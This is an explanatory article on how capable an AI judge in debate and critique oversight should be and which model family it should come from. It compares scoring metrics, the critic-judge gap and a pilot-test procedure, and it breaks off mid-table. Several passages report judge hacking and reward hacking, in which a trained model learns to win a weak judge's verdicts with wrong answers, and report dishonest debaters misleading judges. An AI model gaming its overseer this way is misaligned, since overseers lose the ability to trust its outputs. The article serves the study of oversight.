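# Choosing the judge in AI debate and critique: how capable it should be and from which model family

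## What a judge does in debate and critique

AI debate is a way of checking an AI system's work. Two models argue about an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a third model, reads the exchange and decides which model is right. In critique, a related method, one model gives an answer, another assesses it, and the judge decides whether to accept the answer. Researchers developed both methods for scalable oversight, the problem of overseeing AI on tasks where a supervisor cannot reliably check the result alone.

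Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the debate method in *AI safety via debate*. They started from the fact that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. A person can demonstrate how to pick up a block, and a model can imitate the demonstration. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. If the task is to write a proof thousands of pages long, a person may be unable to judge even the result, because a flaw may be too subtle to find. A second model could point out the flaw, but it could also claim a flaw that doesn't exist, and then someone has to show that the claim is wrong. In debate, the models keep answering each other until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if two copies of the program play the game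 to its end, the novice can count the score.

In the original game, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which debater wins and which loses. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues left that claim to be tested by experiment in each setting.

Irving and colleagues proved a result about an idealised debate, in which the players are perfect and the judge is a program limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a debate lets the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. One example is counting the primes up to some enormous number. One debater, Alice,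 states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and the other debater, Bob, says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The proof requires a judge that never makes a mistake on this last step. Real judges do make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues took the theory to suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own ability limits the result. Anyone choosing a judge would want to know where that threshold lies for their task.

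### One wrong answer under four protocols

In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted a wrong answer from a small model, even though the judge has almost five times as many parameters. The small model had to find how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. It correctly got 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to make 31 instead of 41.

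In that example, the judge was judging directly. It saw the problem and the worked solution, but no reference answer, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. Nothing drew its attention to the last line, which contained the only error. In direct question answering, by contrast, the judge sees only the problem and solves it by itself. Its score on that test shows how hard the task is for it, which is only indirect evidence of how well it spots an error in someone else's solution.

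In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer before the judge. Here the consultant would explain that Peter has 8 and Quincy 28 and that everything comes to 31, and the judge would read this defence alongside the problem. In some versions the judge can also ask questions. Some experimenters assign the answer, so the consultant has to defend 31 in one run and 41 in another. Others let the consultant defend the answer it reached itself, which is called open consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as its baseline. Consultancy looks weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would reject, and debate then looks better than it should.

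In two-sided debate, a model arguing for 41 faces the model arguing for 31, and the judge sees both answers and the exchange. The model arguing for 41 can point out that Peter and Quincy alone drew 36 pictures, so the judge can settle the dispute by checking one addition. Usually the experimenter makes sure that one of the two answers is right. If the debaters choose their own answers, both can be wrong, and the judge then has no correct answer to pick. In an earlier study, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own answers on coding and reasoning tasks. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

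Proposer–critic debate has no rival answer. The proposer submits 31 with its working, the critic gives its assessment, and the judge rules only on whether 31 is correct. How informative an objection is depends on what the critic gains by making it. In Elasky and colleagues' design, the critic is free to agree. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the critic's reward rises as the judge accepts the answer less often. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training, but by late training it rarely did. A judge facing that critic learns almost nothing from the fact that it objects and has to check what the objection says.

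In all of these versions, the judge can see the whole problem. Many debate experiments instead use information asymmetry, where the debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge. Irving and colleagues recommended hidden information as a substitute for superior reasoning, because the AI systems of 2018 were mostly weaker than people. The judge in their own small experiment was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest and a lying player each committed to a digit and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Part of such a gain comes from giving the judge evidence it lacked, so the gain may not carry over to a judge that can see the whole problem and still misses the error.

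### Capability and family are separate choices

A judge may be weaker than the debaters at the task, about as good as they are (it may be the same model), or stronger. It may also come from the debaters' own family, meaning models from one developer that share much of their training data and methods, or from a different one. Any level of capability can go with either choice of family. For example, a small Qwen model judging a large Qwen model is weaker and from the same family. Replacing the judge with a small Llama model that is equally good at the task changes only the family.

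Weaker judges are studied most, because oversight is meant for situations where the overseer is less capable than the model it oversees. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also suggest that a developer could use its previous model to judge the training of its next one. Stronger judges are used when a large model judges the training of a small one, as in Wang's work, where the judges were up to sixteen times the size of the trained model. Researchers often include an equal judge for comparison. Kenton and colleagues, for example, had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge debates between copies of itself, and also had weaker models judge them.

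A "weaker" judge may be slightly or much less capable than the debaters. The capability gap is how much better the debaters are than the judge at the task itself, and Elasky and colleagues measured it by having each model solve the problems alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%. The first gap is about six times the second. The gap can also change during training. In the 2026 training experiments at Google DeepMind, the model being trained started slightly below its judge on mathematics problems and soon overtook it.

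Experiments often change the judge's capability and model family together, so a difference in results could come from either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B. The Claude and Llama judges differ in both developer and ability. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge is related to the debaters, so the results cannot show how an unrelated judge would have done. Wang added one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, that was smaller than the trained model, but concluded that this single case could not separate the effect of size from that of family, because the chat format had also changed. Wang counts Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 as two families even though they share a developer, so "cross-family" does not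 always mean the same thing. A clean test needs at least two families and two levels of capability, with judges matched on the task within each level.

### Two expectations about a similar judge

A weaker judge should find the debaters' arguments easier to follow if its training was similar to theirs, because such models probably set out solutions in similar ways and leave out similar steps. But a judge that learned from the same data may also have picked up the same mistakes, and an argument containing one of them will look sound to it.

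*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced CAPA, a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, and found that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend holds, choosing a judge from another developer provides less independence among frontier models than among less capable ones.

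Both expectations can be right on different questions. A related judge has an advantage when the debaters have the answer and it only has to follow their arguments. But when the proposer and critic have both missed an error, like the wrong sum in the pictures problem, a judge that reads differently from them has the best chance of catching it. Average accuracy over all questions mixes the two cases, so a study could find no effect of family even if the related judge did better on one kind of question and worse on the other. The share of wrong answers that each judge accepts would be a more useful measure.

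### What the verdict is for

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) separates oversight as a training method from oversight as a check on a finished model's output. Someone who only wants to decide whether to use one answer needs a judge that is right often enough. The answering model is fixed, so it does not adapt to the judge's weaknesses.

Rewarding a model in training demands more of a judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Kenton and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each answer, so that six favourable votes gave the proposer a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the judge tends to accept some kind of wrong answer, training will push the model towards producing it. This is called judge hacking, where the model learns to win verdicts through the judge's errors without becoming more correct. The judge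 that passed 31 as the total accepted 22% of the small model's wrong answers before the model was trained and 54% late in its training, while the model's accuracy on fresh problems was 61% both times. Elasky and colleagues therefore care most about wrong answers that the judge accepts, because accepting them teaches the model to repeat them, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

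A model can also judge in place of a person. Irving and colleagues expected this from the start because human time is expensive. They proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, which need not be as clever as the debaters, and comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates. The two can differ considerably. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, on little-known scientific and technical developments, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The models had less room to improve because they started with far more correct answers. Even so, a protocol that does nothing for a model judge may help a person, and success with a model judge is weak evidence that the protocol will help people.

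### How to score a judge

A judge might review 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and accept 54 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. It correctly rejects the other 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is (54 + 20) / 100, or 0.74. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 20 / 40, or 0.50.

A judge that accepts every answer would have an accuracy of 0.60 on these answers, which overstates its ability. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging separate F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right (54 of 74) and the share of right answers that the judge accepts (54 of 60). This mean is 0.81, and it would be low if either share were low. The same calculation for wrong answers gives 0.61, so the judge's macro-F1 is 0.71. A judge that accepts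 every answer scores zero on wrong answers, so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts at once. Write TP for right answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and FN for right answers rejected:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the judge above, that is (54 × 20 − 20 × 6) / √(74 × 60 × 40 × 26), or 0.45. A judge scores 1 if its verdicts are always right and 0 if they are unrelated to correctness. Kenton and colleagues track this number during training and count a fall in it as reward hacking.

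The table adds two judges that decide at random.

| Judge | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Accepts everything | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0 (by convention) |
| Accepts 90% at random | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Accepts half at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |

The coin-flipping judge has the same false-positive rate as the useful one, so that rate means little without knowing how many right answers the judge accepts. Macro-F1 can also mislead. Two judges that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones score 0.44 and 0.49, and the second scores higher only because it accepts fewer answers. Debate tends to make judges accept fewer answers than consultancy does, so a small gain in macro-F1 is worth checking against the underlying counts.

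Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that such a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Wang measured an AUC of 0.87 for the Qwen2.5-7B judge and 0.68 for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, both on answers from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model before training. To turn scores into verdicts, Wang set each judge's cut-off where it accepted 80% of right answers, which makes the false-positive rates of different judges comparable at the start of training.

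Performance gap recovered describes a training method rather than a judge. It is the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that the method closes:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on weaker models' labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines the baseline as the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling as that of the strong model trained on true labels. Kenton and colleagues use a different baseline, the same model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic. Accuracy peaked at 0.7263 for this baseline, 0.7474 with debate training, and 0.7730 with training on true answers. Debate training therefore recovered 0.0211 / 0.0467, or 45%, of the gap, which is about two percentage points of accuracy.

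## Testing whether the critic knows more than the judge

A critic has the best chance of improving a judge's verdicts if it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone. Anyone considering a judge can test this on a few hundred graded answers before comparing sizes or families. The test comes from Elasky and colleagues, who found that a critic helped three judges a great deal and two not at all, then looked for what distinguished the two groups.

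### Five pairings, three of which gained

The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where every cell of the output has to match the solution. The critic is a second copy of the proposer model. It first agrees or disagrees with the proposer's answer. Both models then write two rounds of speeches, and neither sees the other's speech for the current round while writing its own. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic.

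The table gives each model's solve rate when it works alone and the gain in the judge's macro-F1 from replacing consultancy with debate. One point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The gpt-oss models are OpenAI's open-weight models.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debaters solve | Judge solves | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
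| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The last two results rule out a gain of more than about three to five points, but not a smaller one.

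Where debate helped, it was mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Going by the published error counts, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. The rate fell from about 49% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 70% to 47% for Opus 4.5. (Elasky and colleagues report smaller falls, of 7 to 10 points, because they divide by all answers, not just the wrong ones.) The judges rejected about as many right answers after debate as after consultancy. Extra text doesn't explain the improvement, at least on code. When a second consultant also wrote and defended an answer, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did no better than with one, and the Qwen3-4B judge did worse.

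The 14-point gain on code depends partly on the judge's prompt. The original prompt had instructions to trace an example through the program, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject only on a concrete failing input and lean towards accepting when in doubt. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score after debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.847. The gain fell to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more reliable figure, so about half of the original gain came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy baseline. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, and those gains might shrink too. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because that judge then returned more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

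### Which gap predicts the gain

The capability gap doesn't separate the judges that gained from those that didn't. On the same programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B's solve rate is 8.5 percentage points higher than its judge's, and gpt-oss-120B's is 8.7 points higher than its judge's, yet only Qwen3.5-122B's judge gained. Another judge, Qwen3-4B, trails its debaters by 13.2 points and gained nothing.

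Debate can fail to help even when models are better at checking answers than at producing them. Elasky and colleagues found that their debaters solved between 60% and 74% of the problems but, as critics, correctly assessed between 76% and 91% of the answers. The difference was positive in all five pairings, including the two where debate had no effect. A critic that agreed with every answer would be right exactly as often as the proposer, so a positive difference shows only that the critic does better than blanket agreement. It also doesn't measure anything about the judge.

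The gap between critic and judge did separate them. To measure it, Elasky and colleagues scored the critic's decisions to agree or disagree as verdicts, then compared that score with the judge's score when the judge saw only the problem and the bare answer. The critic scores below are calculated from their published counts.

| Judge | Judge alone | Critic alone | Critic–judge gap | Judge with critique |
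|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.856 | +0.195 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.898 | +0.179 | 0.896 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.741 | +0.120 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.735 | +0.006 | 0.752 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.731 | −0.058 | 0.773 |

The gpt-oss-20B judge solves fewer problems than its larger critic, Qwen3.5-35B, but was already better at assessing the answers. The critic missed more than half of the wrong programs, and on average it could add little to the judge's assessment.

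Judges improved more from reading the critique in pairings with larger gaps. With five pairings that could be luck, but the Qwen3.5-122B debates are a better check because Elasky and colleagues judged the same debates again under different conditions. With the simpler prompt, the judge alone scored 0.746, so the gap fell to 0.110 and the gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the gap was 0.055 and the gain was 3.3 points. In both cases the score after debate stayed about the same and the baseline rose.

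This relationship follows almost automatically from the scores. In the three pairings that gained, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so its improvement over judging alone had to be about as large as the gap. The gap is therefore a good estimate of how much a judge would gain by adopting the critic's opinion, but it could miss another benefit. A critic that is no better than the judge on average may still catch different mistakes, and the judge would improve if it could tell the critic's good objections from its bad ones. None of the five pairings showed this clearly, but in all of them the critic and judge came from the same family and may well have missed many of the same mistakes.

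### Checking the critic's claims or repeating them

Elasky and colleagues add the condition that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. For example, one of their programming problems was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only if *s* was below *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the sample inputs and an easy case, found that they worked and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct lower bound, the judge worked it out for itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which neither debater had tested, and found that the program would attempt to build an impossible tree.

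The gpt-oss-20B judge had a similar opportunity. A program printed 4 instead of 1 when *n* was 0, and the critic named that input. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for *n* = 0, and it accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

To see how common each behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. The three judges that gained had done so in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts in every format. gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Among gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the rate was 67% when it saw the answer alone, 82% after consultancy, 31% after a full debate, and 16% when it saw only the answer and the critic's opening assessment. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding rates were 61%, 67%, 53% and 25%.

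A single model did the reviewing and nobody compared its ratings with a person's, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large for sampling error to explain. It's less clear that checking determined success or failure, because in all five pairings a judge that checked also had a better-informed critic, and the two explanations can't be separated.

Later results weaken the explanation based on checking. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post rewritten in June with new data, splits the judges' results by whether the critic was right. The Qwen3.5-35B judge, which had appeared to check almost everything, had a recall (roughly, how often it gave the right verdict) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B, recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions,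 so recall should fall somewhat even for a judge that ignores the critic. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably largely rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. A judge can evidently trace an example and then agree with the critic anyway. The evidence for the critic–judge gap is therefore stronger than the evidence for the condition about checking.

A judge that checks claims can still check the wrong ones. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which Llama debaters argued about fictional worlds whose descriptions were hidden from the judge. The judge could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims. A 70-billion-parameter judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of 318 debates when it could ask no questions, and in 9.4% when it could ask two. Sometimes the other model wrongly labelled an honest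 claim as false, and sometimes the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and trusted that debater more. With 20 questions, the judge made no mistakes, but this was tested in only 39 debates. The set-up differs from one where the judge sees the whole problem, but the results suggest looking at whether the judge checked the claim that the verdict depended on.

### Rebuttals add little to a single verdict

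Elasky and colleagues also tried a shorter protocol, in which the judge sees the answer and the critic's opening assessment but not the later speeches. In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict as after the full debate on 94% to 99% of answers. Neither version had a detectably higher macro-F1.

The critic explains its reasons before the speeches begin, so the speeches are all rebuttal. The rebuttals didn't always correct mistakes. In one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in a correct grid as a 7, and it repeated its claim after the proposer quoted the row back. Rebuttals did change 132 of the 988 verdicts on code from the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, but they didn't make it more accurate overall. Of those changes, 104 were from rejecting to accepting.

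For someone who needs one verdict per answer, a single critique is also much cheaper than a full debate. On the puzzles, Elasky and colleagues estimate that each answer costs $0.76 with one critique and $1.55 with a full debate for the Opus models, and $0.13 and $0.49 for the Gemini models. However, none of these debaters had been trained on the verdicts. Debaters that had learned from winning and losing might make better use of later rounds, but the experiments didn't test this.

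### The mathematics results and the choice of baseline

Elasky and colleagues at first left out mathematics because, in trial runs, models often reached the correct final number through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems only a few months old. A critic could then expose a false step without showing that the final answer was wrong, and the judge ruled only on the final answer. The June update nevertheless included 721 to 745 olympiad-level problems per pairing, after some work to improve the labels. Its results show how well judges predict whether a final answer is correct, which in mathematics is a poor guide to whether they can spot bad reasoning.

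| Debaters and judge | Full debate | Answer and critique | Full consultancy | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Debate clearly improved the gpt-oss judge's score on mathematics over consultancy, from 0.682 to 0.746. Elasky and colleagues therefore count this as one of debate's five successes among eight combinations of models and task. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate just made up for the harm that consultancy did, and used more compute. Hearing the proposer defend its answer made all three judges worse at mathematics, and the transcripts suggested that it led them to agree too readily.

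The bare answer is a more useful baseline than consultancy, because someone choosing a judge would normally have no reason to let the proposer argue for its answer. Measured against the bare answer, the critic clearly helped one of the three judges on mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B, and that gain was five to seven points instead of fifteen. The choice of baseline matters less on code and puzzles, because the three judges that did better with the critic than under consultancy also did better than with the bare answer, by at least 14 points.

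### The dispute over macro-F1

Julian Michael, another debate researcher, objected in a comment on the post that macro-F1 could make debate look better than consultancy even if both judges were guessing. He said a random judge would score 0.5 if it accepted 50% of answers and 0.18 if it accepted 90%. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, the second judge would score 0.40, and 0.18 is close to its score on wrong answers alone. His point still holds, but the difference between the two judges is smaller than he said.

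Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy overstates how well a judge performs if it always agrees. On the Opus puzzles, such a judge would score 60.8% for accuracy and 0.378 for macro-F1. (They say the real Opus 4.5 judge did this after consultancy, but their own table gives it 0.615, so it must have rejected some answers.) They conceded Michael's point about macro-F1 and called it a problem with their preprint. They then calculated what guessing would score at the acceptance rates they had observed. For the Qwen judge on code, guessing would score 0.498 after debate and 0.487 after consultancy, so it could account for about one of the 14 points.

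They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a J of 0.40. A judge that guesses has an expected J of 0, however often it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on a more familiar scale, (J + 1) / 2. The gains remained significant in all five combinations where debate had beaten consultancy. On code, the Qwen judge's balanced accuracy rose by 14.3 points, almost the same as its macro-F1. On mathematics, its macro-F1 rose by 15.5 points but its balanced accuracy by only 6.3, so debate did help, but macro-F1 overstated the gain, as Michael had worried.

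*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer J when a judge will be used to compare models. If one model is right 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of 0.40 will report a difference of 4 points on average. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing among three judges by balanced accuracy found the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for plain accuracy. J has a drawback for training, because it treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. If rewarding wrong answers is a particular concern, the false-positive rate is worth checking separately.

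### A critic with no reason to mislead

Michael also objected that the protocol wasn't really debate and sounded more like a "scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues had told the participants that they were reviewing the answer together and could both win, and the critic was free to agree. In earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, the second debater always had to oppose the first. Elasky and colleagues accepted Michael's description and said they planned to train models under both kinds of incentive.

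The objection matters more if the judge mostly adopts the critic's opinion. People usually use a separate weak judge because they don't yet trust the strong model. If the judge simply repeats what a strong critic says, the strong model is in effect grading itself. That may be acceptable while the critic has nothing to gain from a false assessment. But if the critic earns a reward for every rejected answer, scoring its decisions to agree or disagree is no longer a useful test, and the only informative comparison is between the judge's verdicts with and without the critique.

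The evidence is also thin, with only five pairings, three of which are reused in the mathematics results. Elasky and colleagues call the critic–judge gap a hypothesis that fits their experiments. A reader of the post suggested testing judges from other families, and the researchers replied that they would and would update the preprint. The June update still has only same-family pairings, so it's worth checking for a later version before relying on the result for a judge from another developer.

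### Running a pilot test

Elasky and colleagues recommend a small trial before using debate on a new task. The steps below follow their advice and add others based on the difficulties they had.

1. **Collect a labelled sample.** Take a few hundred answers that the proposer has written for the real task, and establish which are right without using the judge or the critic. Check the labels, too. In an earlier experiment on a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after debate and 30% when they saw the bare answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faulty labels, and later found problems with the instructions or tests in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.
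2. **Run the judge alone.** Show it each problem and the bare answer. Try more than one prompt and keep the best, since a poor prompt lowers this score and makes the critic look more useful than it is. If the judges are people, record their opinions before they read anything else, as Carro and colleagues did.
3. **Run the critic alone.** Record whether it agrees with each answer, and score those decisions against the labels. The difference from the judge's score is the critic–judge gap.
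4. **Run the judge with the critique.** Use the same answers and prompt, with the critic's assessment added. Leave out rebuttals unless the final system needs them.
5. **Read transcripts.** Sample right and wrong answers that the judge accepted and rejected, and see whether it tested the critic's main claim against the problem. Then count its correct verdicts on the answers that the critic got wrong, and compare them with its verdicts on the same answers when it worked alone. Using the same answers prevents harder questions from distorting the comparison.
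6. **Calculate paired intervals.** Both sets of verdicts concern the same answers, so resample the problems many times, keeping each problem's verdicts together, and recalculate the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. In the experiments above, 120 puzzles gave an interval of about 17 to 20 points for the gain, and nearly 1,000 programs gave one of about 7.

At the prices Elasky and colleagues estimated, running the judge both ways on 200 answers would cost about $240 with the Opus models and under $8 with the larger Qwen pair. Both costs include the critiques but not the labels or the original answers.

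The following counts are invented to show how the results fit together. The sample has 200 answers, 120 right and 80 wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 108 of 120 | 44 of 80 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Critic alone | 111 of 120 | 20 of 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Judge with critique | 110 of 120 | 26 of 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

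The gap between critic and judge is about 0.17 in macro-F1, similar to the gaps in the pairings that gained. With the critique, the judge's false-positive rate falls from 55% to 32.5%. The judge rejects 22 wrong answers that it had accepted without the critique, and accepts 4 that it had rejected. The 95% interval for the fall, calculated from those changes, is about 11 to 34 percentage points. Balanced accuracy rises by 12 points, with an interval of about 6 to 18.

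The critic is wrong about 29 answers: the 20 wrong ones it endorsed and the 9 right ones it objected to. Suppose the judge alone had been correct on 12 of those 29 and is correct on only 6 after reading the critique. On the other 171 answers, its correct verdicts rise from 132 to 158. The critique is worth using to decide whether to accept this proposer's answers, because the gain of 26 correct verdicts far outweighs the loss of 6. But where the critic is wrong, the judge gets only half as many answers right as it would alone. If training or a new task made the critic less reliable, the judge's accuracy would probably fall too, so the developer should repeat the test whenever the critic changes.

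## How much weaker than the debaters the judge can be

A pilot test shows whether one critic helps one judge. Someone choosing among several judges also needs to know how much weaker than the debaters a judge can be and still use their arguments. No experiment has found a gap in ability that is safe for every task, but the weakest judges often gained little or nothing from a debate. The judge's own ability seems to matter more than the debaters'.

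The most encouraging early results don't answer the question, because the judges in those experiments lacked a text that the debaters had read.

### Early experiments hid a text from the judge

Researchers first tested debate mostly on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. The debaters read the whole text, while the judge saw only the question, the possible answers and the debate. In the first studies, in 2022, people were both the debaters and the judges, and debates of one or two turns didn't make the judges significantly more accurate.

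Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. So a judge may benefit from debate only when the debaters are good enough. They also expected some questions to end in stalemate because the best arguments on both sides would be too complex for the judge to follow, which seems more likely with a weaker judge. They did not test questions that draw on large bodies of scientific knowledge, or judges who started with a strong opinion.

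*Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between language models helped weaker models and people to judge correctly, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This was the best evidence so far that a weak judge could supervise a strong model, but it depended heavily on quotations. Debaters could quote a text that was hidden from the judges, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan's results, judges improved more when they saw the quotations alone than when they saw them with the arguments. Extra rounds of debate didn't help. The judges seem to have benefited mainly from reading parts of the text.

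### A missing text and a missing skill

Suppose the judge must decide why a character left a ship, but only the debaters have the story. One debater quotes the line in which the captain dismisses her. The judge reads English as well as the debaters do, so that line may be enough to decide the answer.

Now suppose the question is about the energy of an electron in a magnetic field, and the judge can see everything the debaters see. One debater says the other used the wrong formula for the electron's spin, and the other says the formula is right. A judge that couldn't have solved the problem may not be able to tell which of them is correct, and no quotation can supply the physics it lacks. Debate can still help if the dispute is over something easier than the original problem, such as a multiplication. If the dispute is over the step the judge doesn't understand, the judge has to guess or go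 by which debater sounds better.

The gains from debate shrink once the judge can see everything, partly because the debate then supplies only reasoning, not facts, and the weaker judge has limited skill in assessing that reasoning. The judge also starts from a higher baseline. Without the text, it has little besides general knowledge and the wording of the answers, so a single genuine quotation can help a lot. When it can see the whole problem, it already gets the easier questions right, and a clever argument for the wrong answer can make it get some of those wrong.

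Kenton and colleagues tested both situations. When they hid a text from the judges, most judges were more accurate after a debate than without one. But every judge, including the weakest, was most accurate when it read the text itself. For a real system, that means giving the judge whatever material the debaters have, unless there is some reason it can't have it.

### Four judges of the same debates

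The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues remain one of the clearest tests of judge capability because they changed the judge while keeping Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. They used nine tasks, each with 128 questions that offered one right and one wrong answer. Three tasks hid a text from the judge. Another five were text-only, hid nothing, and covered general knowledge, difficult science, common misconceptions, formal logic and school mathematics. The ninth used images, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it.

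The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone. In the hidden-text tasks, the judge didn't have the text in either case.

| Judge | Relation to the debaters | Text hidden | Nothing hidden |
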